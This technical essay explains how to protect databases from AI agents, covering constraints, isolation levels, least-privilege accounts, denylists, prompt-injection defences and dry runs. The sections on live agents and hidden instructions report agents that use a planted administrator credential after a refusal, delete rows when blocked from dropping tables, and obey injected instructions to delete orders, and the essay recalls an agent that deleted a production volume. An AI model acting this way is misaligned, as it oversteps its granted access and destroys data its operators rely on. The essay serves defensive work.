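Edgar Codd, who invented the relational database, wanted integrity rules kept in the database's catalogue rather than in application programs. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) explain in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* why this mostly didn't happen. The SQL standard has had a general command for such rules, `CREATE ASSERTION`, since 1992, but the only major system they know of that supports it is Oracle 26ai, with significant limitations. Checking a rule that spans several tables can be slow, and it is hard to predict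 how much work it will take. It also complicates simultaneous transactions. For these reasons, developers moved the rules into their own code.

Developers also leave out rules that any database could enforce. *Technical Debt in Data-Intensive Software Systems* (2019) lists reasons for not declaring foreign keys, including keeping the design flexible and avoiding conflicts when deleting data. *LLM-FK* (2026) adds two more reasons, speed and the migration of old systems to new databases. *Leveraging Application Data Constraints to Optimize Database-Backed Web Applications* (2022) found that most of the rules it inferred from application code were not declared in the database.

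Checks in code are useful because they can give the customer a readable message, call an outside service and change with the next release. They also protect the data reasonably well as long as every write passes through them, but that is hard to ensure even without agents. In the online-shop software Oscar, the code checked that an email address was new when a customer registered, but not when an existing customer changed theirs. Several accounts ended up with the same address, and their owners had trouble logging in.

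Huang and colleagues traced 143 constraints in five applications that developers had added only after creating the columns they applied to. On average, 19 months passed before someone noticed and fixed the omission. The team had detailed user reports for 30 of the resulting problems. In 22 of these, the code had no check, and in four it checked only some paths. In the last four, the code checked every path, but bad data still got in, apparently because two requests ran at once.

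An agent with direct SQL access is one more way to write to the database without going through the application's checks. It can see the tables and their declared constraints, but not the code that requires approval for a refund. Kalumin and Deshpande concede that the rules could instead be in a software layer that all writes must go through, but they think this only moves the enforcement elsewhere. Such a layer may be the cheaper choice for a company whose agent uses only a well-tested API.

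### What models do when told the rules

Putting the rules in the prompt would be easier than changing the database. Kalumin and Deshpande tested this approach on the database of a fictional teaching platform, using six rules that its tables didn't declare. Two rules required IDs and names to be unique across three tables of posts, texts and videos. Two more required IDs and email addresses to be unique across three tables of people. The fifth limited each instructor to five advisees, and the sixth required everyone with the same role to have the same access profile.

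For each of the six rules, they described one specific insert or update and had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra write the SQL. Each model made five attempts without the rules in the prompt and five with all six stated, for a total of 60 answers in each condition.

| What the SQL did | Rules not stated | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Made the change with no check | 60 | 4 |
| Made the change only if a condition held, and otherwise did nothing, without an error | 0 | 40 |
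| Checked first and raised an error on a violation | 0 | 15 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 1 |

The first column is unsurprising because no model could guess a limit of five advisees. Any agent is in the same position when its database doesn't declare its rules.

The second column is more useful. Most answers included a check, and a correct check would protect the data if nobody else was writing at the time. But in the 40 silent cases, the caller has to look at the number of affected rows to discover that nothing changed. A refund agent that overlooks a count of zero may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

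The 15 answers that raised an error had a different weakness, because a check followed by a write is unsafe when two transactions run at once, unless the SQL also prevents them from interfering. Only one of the 60 answers used PostgreSQL's general solution, serializable isolation with retries. Some used locks, and the most extreme locked seven of the eight tables to insert one row. The SQL also became much longer, with the average for one rule rising from 16 words to 153. Several answers contained unfilled placeholders.

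Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL but didn't run it, so these figures count unsafe designs, not how often data would have gone wrong. The test was also small and allowed only a single answer, whereas an agent working in a loop would see the row count and might react to it. Newer models may also write better checks. Even so, a constraint only has to be declared correctly once, while an agent that writes its own checks could get one wrong in any new statement.

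### Two refunds at once

Suppose two managers each approve a $70 refund on the $120 order, and two agents process them at the same time. Each agent's transaction adds up the existing refunds, checks that the new total stays within $120, and inserts its refund.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds up past refunds: $0 | |
| 2 | | Adds up past refunds: $0 |
| 3 | $0 + $70 is within $120, so it inserts $70 | |
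| 4 | | $0 + $70 is within $120, so it inserts $70 |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits, and the total is $140 |

This is write skew. Both checks were correct when they ran, and the two transactions inserted different rows, so neither overwrote the other's changes. Write skew can also happen outside databases. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes one coding agent deleting an unused definition while another adds a reference to it in a different file.

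The isolation level determines whether a database allows this. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes three levels that behave differently. At Read Committed, the default, each statement sees what other transactions had committed when that statement began. At Repeatable Read, every statement sees the data as it was when the transaction's first statement began. Agent B cannot see the uncommitted $70 at either level. Serializable guarantees that committed transactions have the same effect as if they had run one at a time.

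*TOKI* (2026), a paper on the stored memory of AI agents, measured write skew on PostgreSQL 17.10 with 30 runs of two competing writers. It occurred in every run at Read Committed and Repeatable Read, and in none at Serializable, which cancelled one of the two writers each time. The experiment deliberately set up the collision, so these rates don't predict how often a real shop would see one.

Agents make such collisions more likely because a model may take several seconds between reading the total and writing the refund. If an agent sends the check and the insert as separate tool calls without `BEGIN`, they run as separate transactions, and no isolation level can prevent the collision. The check and the insert should be in one transaction, preferably inside a stored procedure that the agent calls once.

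### Stopping the second refund

With serializable isolation, PostgreSQL tracks which transactions read data that others then changed. If running the transactions one at a time, in any order, could not have produced the same result, it cancels one of them with error code 40001. The program has to run that transaction again from the start. On the second attempt, the check counts the $70 already refunded and rejects another $70.

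The tracking and retries take some work, but the tracking doesn't make other transactions wait. The amount of work depends partly on indexes. If PostgreSQL has to scan the whole refunds table to add up one order's refunds, it treats the transaction as having read the whole table, and it may then cancel a refund because of another refund on an unrelated order. Declaring a foreign key doesn't create an index on `order_id`, so the shop has to add one.

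Serializable isolation works only if all the transactions involved use it, and this is easy to get wrong. Kingsbury, who tests databases for consistency errors, reported an apparent violation in PostgreSQL 18.4 in *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE* (2026). The test program had caused it by running single statements outside serializable mode. The anomaly disappeared once serializable became the default for the whole session, so a company should set that default for its agent's connections too.

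The report did lead to the discovery of some real gaps. Borodin (2026) described two that involve `INSERT ... ON CONFLICT`, a command that handles an existing row without an error. If the command writes nothing, PostgreSQL doesn't record that it read the row, and can miss a conflict. In another case, a transaction that rolls back to a savepoint (a marker partway through) can discard the serialization error and commit anyway. Borodin judged a patch for the savepoint problem ready in August 2026. These cases are narrow, and a refund procedure can avoid both `ON CONFLICT` and savepoints.

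A row lock is simpler. Each transaction begins with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` on the order, which makes the second one wait until the first has finished. At Read Committed, the second transaction then adds up the refunds again, gets $70 and stops. At Repeatable Read, the same lock doesn't protect the limit, because the second transaction still reads the data as it was before it began to wait. Locks also delay other transactions that need the row, and they protect the limit only if every program that inserts a refund takes the lock and checks the total.

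*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks for agents when wasting a model call is worse than losing the chance to work in parallel. In its tests, though, the model call ran even when the agent failed to get the lock, so the saving is theoretical. The argument for locks is weaker if a stored procedure does the check, because ordinary code can then repeat the check without calling the model again.

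The third remedy is to keep a running total in the order's own row, where a `CHECK` can see it:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
  ADD COLUMN refunded numeric NOT NULL DEFAULT 0,
  ADD CONSTRAINT refund_limit CHECK (refunded <= amount_paid);
```

A trigger on the refunds table adds each new amount to `refunded`. Both transactions now have to change the same row. At Read Committed, the second waits for the first to commit and then works from the updated value. It gets $70 + $70 = $140, the `CHECK` fails, and PostgreSQL discards the second refund. (`amount_paid` must be `NOT NULL` as well, or an order without a payment would pass.)

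| Remedy | What happens to the second $70 | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serializable isolation | PostgreSQL cancels it, and the retry finds $70 already refunded | Tracking and retries | Some transactions use a weaker level |
| Row lock on the order | It waits, then finds $70 already refunded | Waiting | A writer skips the lock or the check, or the level is Repeatable Read |
| Running total with a `CHECK` | It waits, then the `CHECK` rejects $140 | An extra write for each refund | Someone changes the total directly, or the trigger misses a kind of change |

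For this shop, the running total is the best choice. It enforces the limit even if an agent unaware of it sends a bare `INSERT`. The shop still has to stop the agent from changing `refunded` directly, and the trigger has to handle corrections and deletions of refunds. Refunds on the same order have to queue, which hardly matters. Queueing would matter more with a daily limit on the whole shop's refunds, because every refund would wait for the same row.

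A descriptive constraint name also helps, because a model that sees `refund_limit` in an error can identify the rule it broke. But the model may respond by trying to remove whatever blocked it. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume to fix a credentials problem, and a refund agent with enough access could delete an old refund to keep a new one within the limit.

### Constraint indexes

The running total is a small example of a general technique, the shadow table, in which triggers copy the relevant values into one place where an ordinary constraint can check them. The technique is correct, but it adds disk writes to every change. Kalumin and Deshpande propose a faster alternative called a constraint index.

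A constraint index keeps in the server's memory only the values that a rule depends on. In the teaching platform, for example, one index holds the IDs of all students, instructors and other people, though their full records are in separate tables. A transaction that adds a student locks the new ID, looks it up in the index, reserves it, and then inserts the row. Another transaction that tries to use the same ID for an instructor has to wait, even though it writes to a different table. If the first transaction fails, the system undoes the reservation before it releases the lock. After a restart, the system rebuilds the index from the tables.

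The PostgreSQL extension was tested on a database of about 5.7 million records, with 256 programs sending requests at once. The table shows throughput, in thousands of transactions per second, for four of the workloads. It compares constraint indexes with the faster of two correct versions based on shadow tables.

| Workload | No enforcement | Best shadow-table version | Constraint index | Speed-up |
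|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding people with unique IDs and emails | 87.7 | 57.8 | 79.6 | 1.38 times |
| Changing advisers, with at most five advisees each | 49.2 | 25.2 | 38.7 | 1.54 times |
| Linking people to content, with a limit on both sides | 91.9 | 36.6 | 88.1 | 2.41 times |
| Mixed operations with several rules | 52.6 | 37.1 | 44.4 | 1.20 times |

The gain in the third row is the maximum, and most workloads gained between 10% and 50%. A company that has avoided such rules because they slow the database may care more about the comparison with no enforcement. On all the workloads that relied fully on constraint indexes, the system kept between 79% and 99% of its speed without enforcement.

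Companies can't yet use this to contain an agent. Kalumin and Deshpande wrote the code for each rule by hand, and the prototype works only if everything that writes to the database calls its functions. It doesn't stop an agent that sends plain SQL, which is the kind of agent that motivated the work.

They also suggest a way to introduce uncertain rules, which doesn't depend on the new indexes. The database would at first only report violations of a proposed rule, then block them once the reports showed that the rule was right. The shop can do much the same today by running its violation query every night for a few weeks before adding the constraint.

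### Legal but wrong values

Constraints can't catch a wrong value that the rules allow. In the booking example from Van hamme and colleagues, the agent cancelled paid bookings along with unpaid ones. Customers do cancel paid bookings, so a table of legal transitions has to permit that change, and the database would accept the faulty statement.

Tighter rules can prevent some of these errors. If each refund must reference an order line and match its price, a foreign key on both columns rejects a $120 refund for a $40 item, and a unique constraint prevents a second refund of the same line. However, the shop can then no longer refund half the price of a scratched item without a new rule.

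The agent can still refund the wrong order line. If the order contained a kettle and a toaster at $40 each and the customer sent back the kettle, a refund for the toaster would satisfy every constraint. The database could reject it only if the warehouse had already recorded which item was in the parcel.

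## Limiting what the agent's credentials allow

Unlike the shop's constraints, permissions can stop the agent from emptying the refunds table. Before a database runs a statement, it checks whether the account that sent it has the necessary permission, and rejects the statement if not. If the agent's account can't delete refunds, the agent can't empty the table, whatever SQL it writes.

Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), this is harder with agents than with ordinary programs because agents are valued for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. The paper proposes applying least privilege to the list of tools, each call and its arguments, the amount of data a call returns, and any helper agents the main agent starts.

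### Setting up the agent's account

Each agent should have its own account for each kind of task. Many companies instead connect an agent through one shared account that can read more data than most of the people using it are allowed to see. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database then can't identify who made a request. With separate accounts, engineers can also see in the logs which agent made a change, and can disable that agent without stopping anything else.

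The account should be read-only by default. In PostgreSQL, the refund agent's permissions could look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, refunds, approvals, open_cases TO refund_agent;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE issue_refund(integer, numeric) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE issue_refund(integer, numeric) TO refund_agent;
```

The new table `open_cases` lists the orders for which a customer has asked for a refund. The agent can read four tables but can change data only through the stored procedure `issue_refund`. The agent's account can't write to the tables, so the procedure needs the option `SECURITY DEFINER`, which makes it run with its owner's permissions. PostgreSQL lets every account call a new procedure by default, and the `REVOKE` removes that permission.

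An agent that handles data doesn't need to change the schema. PostgreSQL lets a table's owner alter or drop it, but write access alone doesn't allow either. The common mistake is to let the agent log in with the application's account, which often owns the tables because it created them. `GRANT ALL` is also too broad, because it includes `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table in one step, and the right to add triggers.

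Row-level limits narrow the account further. This policy lets the agent read only orders with an open case:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY open_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO refund_agent
  USING (id IN (SELECT order_id FROM open_cases));
```

Once row-level security is on, ordinary accounts without a policy of their own can't read any rows, so the warehouse program would have nothing to pack. The policy doesn't apply to `issue_refund` if the same account owns both the procedure and the table, so the procedure has to check for an open case itself.

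The credential should expire soon after the task and work in only one environment. An expiry date on a PostgreSQL password prevents new logins but doesn't end a session that is already open, so the program that starts the agent must also close the agent's connection. Staging needs its own account and password, so that an agent that tries to connect to the wrong database can't log in.

Finally, the agent should not have access to any credential stronger than its own. The limits above do little if the administrator's password is in the agent's working folder, in its settings or in a table it can read. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends keeping reusable credentials in a vault, a separate service that stores secrets. The agent's code names the service it wants to call, and the vault makes sure the call is authenticated. In the paper's tests of one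 product, Corvic Security Vault, the agent completed such calls without holding a reusable credential. The tests covered only the authors' own account. A vault does not stop a harmful request that the stored credential permits, so that credential should be narrow too.

### How broad tokens get issued

The token that the PocketOS agent found was the broadest kind that Railway issues. Abdelwahab lists four ways to authenticate a request there, from broadest to narrowest:

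| Type | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, in every workspace the user belongs to |
| Workspace token | One workspace; meant for a team's automated builds and releases |
| Project token | One project, or a single environment within it |
| OAuth | What a user has explicitly allowed an outside application to do |

People choose broad tokens because they work everywhere, while a token that is too narrow causes an error on the first day that someone has to go back and fix. But nobody notices that a token is too broad until something misuses it.

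The narrower tokens might not have protected PocketOS. As Abdelwahab describes them, the first three differ in where they apply, and only OAuth has detailed permissions for what an application may do. A token for the staging environment could not have affected the production volume. But Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and if those domains were in production, a project token for production might still have been able to delete the volume. An operator therefore has to ask the provider both which resources a token covers and which actions it allows on them.

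Railway now also has a server that connects agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools. The user chooses in a browser which workspaces and projects the agent can access, and the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk. This removes the kind of long-lived token that the PocketOS agent found. An agent can still misuse any tool it is given, however, so Abdelwahab's claim that a predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

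Operators also cannot rely on agents to choose a less privileged tool when it would suffice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### Permissions compared with a denylist

Some companies leave the agent's account unchanged and put a denylist in front of the database, which is a filter that blocks statements matching listed patterns, such as any that contain `DROP TABLE`. A denylist is quick to install because nobody has to redesign the accounts.

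Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compared the two approaches. They wrote 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting rows in bulk or running a staging clean-up on production. Scripts, rather than a model, then made these mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The databases held data for an invented shop, and every fiftieth record carried a "legal hold" mark. A mistake counted as a loss if it permanently destroyed or altered a marked record.

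The least-privilege accounts, set up according to each vendor's documentation, could read, insert, update and delete rows but not change the schema. SQLite has no user accounts, so the comparison covers the other three databases. In those three, 53 combinations of mistake and database caused a loss when the account had full rights and no backup was ready. The table shows how many of the 53 losses each protection prevented. It includes only the stronger of the study's two denylists.

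| Class of mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Denylist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting rows in bulk | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Updating rows in bulk | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing the schema | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a stronger credential | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Confusing staging with production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
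| Evading the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table inside a transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The denylist prevented 38 losses and least privilege 29, but these totals shouldn't decide which is better, because the same people wrote the denylist and the library of mistakes in the same week. For example, the denylist blocks updates without a `WHERE` clause, and the library's bulk updates have none. Least privilege had a similar advantage with schema changes, since the accounts were defined as unable to make them. That was the only class in which least privilege beat the denylist by the margin Kaya and colleagues had set in advance, and they attribute the result to the design.

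A permission applies to the operation itself, however the statement is written. A denylist compares the statement's text with patterns, so a statement written differently can evade it. A denylist is still useful as a second layer for operations the account must be allowed to perform, such as updates, where it can catch a careless statement that affects every row.

Neither protection prevented the mix-up between staging and production, because the clean-up was an ordinary deletion and the test account had rights in both. This is a good reason to limit each credential to one environment, since an account that worked only in staging could not have deleted anything in production.

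### Live agents with and without least privilege

Kaya and colleagues then replaced the scripts with agents and ran 9,468 trials with six small open-weight models on nine database systems. Each agent had up to 15 turns and three tools, which let it run a statement, list the objects in the database and report at the end. Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. One task asked the agent to free disk space, another to clean up staging, and a third to repair a failing revenue report in which a few orders had negative totals.

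The main comparison tested four of the models on the same tasks, both with the account from the vendor's quick-start guide, which usually has full privileges, and with a least-privilege account. Each system had 432 trials with each account (12 tasks in three wordings, four models, three repetitions). SQLite is missing from the table because it has no accounts.

| System | Any marked record lost, default account | Least privilege | Original record lost, default account | Least privilege |
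|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(One ClickHouse trial with the default account is left out. Cassandra's low numbers come from its automatic snapshots, which undid almost all the damage.)

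Least privilege looks very different in the two pairs of columns. On PostgreSQL, losses fell from 59 to 22 by the broader measure and not at all by the narrower one. The measures differ because of a backup copy of the orders table, which the experimenters had placed next to the original. In 215 of the 392 losses with the default account, the only marked records the agent destroyed were in this copy. One task told the agent to remove everything except five named tables, which didn't include the backup. The least-privilege account on PostgreSQL couldn't drop a table, so the copy survived. That would help a company that depends on such a copy, but the live orders were no safer than with the default account.

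The least-privilege account made the original records safer where it blocked the operation that had been destroying them. In Valkey, an in-memory data store, nearly all the losses came from commands that "flush" (empty) a whole database, and the new account couldn't run those commands. However, the size of the effect is partly due to the setup. Every connection started in the database that held production data, so 23 of the flushes emptied production only because the agent had not switched to staging first.

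Kafka stores streams of messages in topics. Deleting topics or their records had caused 12 of its 14 losses, and the restricted account could do neither. The other two came from writes that the account still allowed, so the absence of losses with that account is partly luck. Kafka's documentation has no ready-made set of permissions for an application's account, so Kaya and colleagues wrote their own, which were stricter than the ready-made sets for the other systems.

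On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the recommended accounts still had `DELETE` and `UPDATE` permissions, and agents used them. In the disk-space task, when the database blocked the agent from emptying or dropping a table, the agent then deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In many of the other losses, an instruction hidden in the data led the agent to run an ordinary deletion.

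Kaya and colleagues tested the vendors' general recipe for an application that reads and writes data, which is too broad for most of the tasks. They didn't test an account that can only read and call a checked procedure, so their results aren't evidence that least privilege doesn't work on relational databases. The refund agent's account from the start of this section could not have run any of those deletions.

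The restricted accounts did little harm to ordinary work. On four simple control tasks, success on PostgreSQL was 94% with either account, and the largest drop was 9 percentage points, on Cassandra. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8% to 26% of these tasks even with the default account, so a drop there would have been hard to detect.

### How firm these findings are

Kaya and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and main measures on 8 October 2026, before the experiment. By the registered measure, shown in the first pair of columns in the table, least privilege reduced losses on six of the eight systems. The researchers added the comparison of original records after they had seen the results, so it deserves less confidence, although it is the more useful measure for most operators.

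Even the registered comparison has fewer independent observations than its 432 trials, because repeating a trial gave the same outcome about 95% of the time. If each task in a given wording counts as one observation, only Valkey and Kafka show a clear effect. If each of the roughly dozen task types counts as one observation, no system's difference remains significant for original records. The explanation for the losses is convincing because it matches what each account could do, but the exact percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold at another company.

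Three of the seven registered hypotheses met their criteria. One was that permissions work better than the denylist for schema changes, which followed from the design. Another concerned backups. The third was that attempted damage varies more between database systems than between models, but it failed in some later analyses that excluded changes requested in the tasks.

The models all ran on one laptop and had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, except one with 35 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Stronger models might make fewer careless deletions, but they might also be better at getting around a refusal. The study's team develops LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and also sells a commercial product. It disclosed that LibreDB's own connection for agents relies on the database's read-only mode, so the team would benefit from a result in favour of permissions.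 The mixed results don't seem promotional, and the team has published its code and records.

### When an agent comes across a stronger credential

Kaya and colleagues had also planted an administrator's credential in the data. Under least privilege, agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), mostly after the database had refused a request. But they came across the credential in only 106 trials, so they used it in about one in four of the trials where they saw it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it. Two of the other three main models never used it, although they rarely saw it.

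This count is post hoc. The registered test covered a single task, in which the agents never found the credential, so the result was 0 of 288. In 127 of those trials, however, the agent tried to log in under another identity it had guessed, and every attempt failed.

Eighteen of the 24 uses were for a schema change that the user had requested but the agent's own account couldn't make. In these cases the agent was trying to finish its job, like the PocketOS agent with its mismatched credentials. Two of the 24 uses ended in permanent loss.

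Restricting the agent's own account can't stop it from using a stronger credential it finds, because the database accepts any valid credential. The operator has to remove stronger credentials from everything the agent can read and make sure that default administrator passwords don't work. A tool for asking a person to make a schema change would probably also help, because it would give the agent a legitimate way to proceed when the database refuses the change.

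### Instructions hidden in stored data

Anyone can write to a shop, so a refund agent that reads customer messages is exposed to prompt injection. In this attack, text that the model processes contains instructions, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. In a database, the text might be in a product review, a delivery note or a support message, and it can stay there for months before an agent reads it.

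*Data Agents Under Attack* tested six systems that answer questions about a company's data, two of them commercial cloud services. Its list of eight weaknesses includes trusting instructions stored in table fields and connecting through over-privileged accounts. It found that every system had at least five of the eight.

One task in the study by Kaya and colleagues tested how much permissions help. The user asked for a summary of recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders. On the four systems that use SQL, agents followed this instruction in 77 of the 191 trials in which they read the note. The least-privilege account made no difference on PostgreSQL, where the agent followed the instruction in 11 of 36 trials with either account. A read-only account would have been enough for the summary, and it would have protected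 the orders even if the agent tried to delete them.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured what models chose to do separately from what those choices caused. Five small models worked on tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read text that contained a malicious instruction. Each time a model chose an action, the experiment sent the same request to the service with a broad token and with tokens limited to the task's actions and resources. The models chose an action outside their task 2,054 times in about 6,400 decisions. None of these requests succeeded with the limited tokens, while 1,649 succeeded with the broad token, for a harmful-action rate of 8.9% to 37.8% depending on the model.

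The zero follows almost by definition, since a token that lists the permitted actions rejects all others. Two other results are more informative. The limited tokens never blocked a permitted request, and most models carried on safely after a refusal, although the weakest did so only 54% of the time. Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the models then completed the user's task correctly. The limited tokens can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as a message that persuades the refund agent to refund the customer who wrote it.

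Other defences limit what the data can influence. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe several ways to build an agent like this:

- The agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. This suits a simple customer-service bot.
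- The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any data. A hidden instruction can't add an action, though it may still change the content of one, such as the text of an email.
- One model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, while another has the tools but never reads the text. Ordinary software passes values between them.

The shop could use the third design. A model without tools would read the customer's message and return an order number and one of five fixed reasons for the refund. The agent with access to `issue_refund` would receive only those two values. A dishonest message could still produce the wrong reason, but it couldn't give the agent a new command.

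These designs make the agent less capable. For an agent that answers questions with SQL, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having it write its query and analysis code in advance, so that no model ever processes the rows. The agent then can't check whether the result answers the question and try another query if it doesn't. That limitation is acceptable for a routine report but a serious drawback in an open-ended investigation.

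The database can also enforce such limits itself. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes policies on how data flows through a query, which ordinary access rights don't cover. In one example, every row has a field that records whether someone has checked its text, and the system rewrites each of the agent's queries to drop any result that depends on an unchecked row. In early tests with a simpler policy based on counting rows, rewriting added almost no time to most queries. But somebody still has to decide what counts as checked. An agent can't summarise new support messages if the policy hides them until a person has read them.

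### Permissions generated for each task

Hagverdiyev wrote the limits for every task by hand. That works for a refund agent, which does the same job all day, but a general office assistant may get a different request every few minutes. Several papers from autumn 2026 therefore describe attempts to generate the permissions from the request instead.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model on 500 descriptions of office tasks at an invented company to predict which of 15 permissions each task needs. The system grants a permission only if the employee's department may have it and the model predicts that the task requires it. Noyan measured exposure by weighting each permission by its risk, and compared the system with an agent that holds all 15 permissions. On the 100 test tasks, the department limits alone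 reduced exposure by 27.9%, and adding the model increased the reduction to 84.4%. Further rules against dangerous combinations of permissions added no measurable benefit.

Part of that reduction came from withholding permissions that the tasks needed. The system withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, more than twice the 10% that Noyan had set as the limit for practical use. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, did so in only 11% of tasks, but it granted something unnecessary in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. The permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants. It is also very coarse, since it doesn't specify a table or row.

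In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) have a language model propose short-lived permissions and a fixed program check them before any side effect takes place. What a piece of text can authorize also depends on its source. For example, a user's explicit request may determine where data goes, but text from a document should not have that authority.

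All such systems are weakest at the step where they turn a task description into permissions. The description can be ambiguous, and an attacker who can influence it may obtain more access than the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these methods. It argues that a fair test would count wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. For now, generated permissions are best used only to narrow a fixed limit that a person has set, as in Noyan's design. A company whose agent has one narrow job can do without generated permissions.

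### What restricted access costs

All these limits have a drawback when the agent's job is to diagnose a live system. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed Claude Code through eight database incidents at a large technology company over ten days. The agent could read all the code but couldn't query the production database, so it wrote queries that a person ran through a read-only connection.

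Five of the incidents depended on several processes running at once. In all five, the agent's first explanation was wrong and it lacked access to important evidence. Missing access was the only obstacle in one case, but in the other four the agent had also made a reasoning error, such as misunderstanding what a rollback would discard. The agent needed no further access for the remaining three incidents.

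One of the five involved a deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. The application's log had cut off the part of the error message that named the processes involved, and the agent couldn't open the database server's log, which had the full message. In another incident, the agent had to write a small program and release it to production to list the current locks. Restrictions on reading are meant to protect the live system, but this one led to an extra change to it.

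The study can't show that more access would have prevented the mistakes, because it didn't include an agent that had more access. Pinto directed the agent as part of his job and classified the incidents alone. About 79% of the model calls went to a DeepSeek model that the company preferred for its cost, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the reasoning errors. "Access more than reasoning" is a fair description of these eight incidents, but four of the five difficult ones involved both access and reasoning.

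Read-only access would be enough to get nearly all the evidence that Pinto's agent lacked, including lock lists, complete error messages, live measurements and a clear sign of which environment it was in. Least privilege doesn't require withholding this evidence from an agent whose task is diagnosis. Pinto proposes a read-only service that provides such information and records every request, within the company's existing security controls. PostgreSQL's built-in role `pg_read_all_stats` already covers part of this by letting an account read activity and statistics for the whole server without giving it the right to change a table.

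Read access also carries risks. The activity views include the text of other users' queries, which may contain customers' names or card details, and a badly written query can slow the database for everyone. Setting a time limit on the account's queries helps prevent accidental slowdowns, but in PostgreSQL the agent can change that limit within its own session. Heavy queries should go to a replica, a second server that continuously receives the production data. A replica doesn't show the locks on the main server, so an agent investigating a deadlock still needs limited read access to the main server.

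## Previewing a change before it is applied

An agent can still do damage through an account with limited permissions. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to correct delivery dates. Its account can read every order but update only the date column. The agent can't delete orders, but it can still give them all the same date. A dry run shows what a change would do without making it, so a program or a person can stop a bad change before it is applied.

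### Counting rows and rolling back

The simplest dry run makes the change inside a transaction, reads the number of affected rows and rolls back. Suppose a customer asks, in support case 88, for order 1042 to arrive on 12 December, and the agent sends this:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET deliver_by = '2026-12-12'
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM open_cases WHERE ticket = 88);
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 48000`, and 48,000 is the total number of orders in the shop. The table `open_cases` has a column named `order_id` but none named `id`, so PostgreSQL resolves the inner `id` to the `id` of the order it is checking, and every order matches itself. The statement is valid and has a `WHERE` clause, so a denylist that blocks updates without one would let it through.

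The count protects the data only if something acts on it. The tool that runs the agent's SQL can do so with a row limit:

```sql
DO $$
DECLARE n bigint;
BEGIN
  UPDATE orders SET deliver_by = '2026-12-12'
  WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM open_cases WHERE ticket = 88);
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n <> 1 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'expected 1 order, but % would change', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
```

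The exception makes PostgreSQL discard all 48,000 changes. Once the agent corrects the inner `id` to `order_id`, the count is 1 and the update commits. The tool should add this wrapper itself and accept only one statement at a time, because otherwise the agent could send its own `COMMIT` before the count runs. The limit should come from the developer or the task, since an agent that can set its own limit may increase it after an error.

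A row limit doesn't catch a change to one wrong order. With `RETURNING` added to the statement, PostgreSQL lists the changed rows, so a reviewer can see that the agent picked order 1024 instead of 1042. The reported row count can also be too low, because it leaves out rows deleted through `ON DELETE CASCADE` or changed by a trigger. For example, PostgreSQL may report one deleted row for a customer when the deletion also removed a hundred orders.

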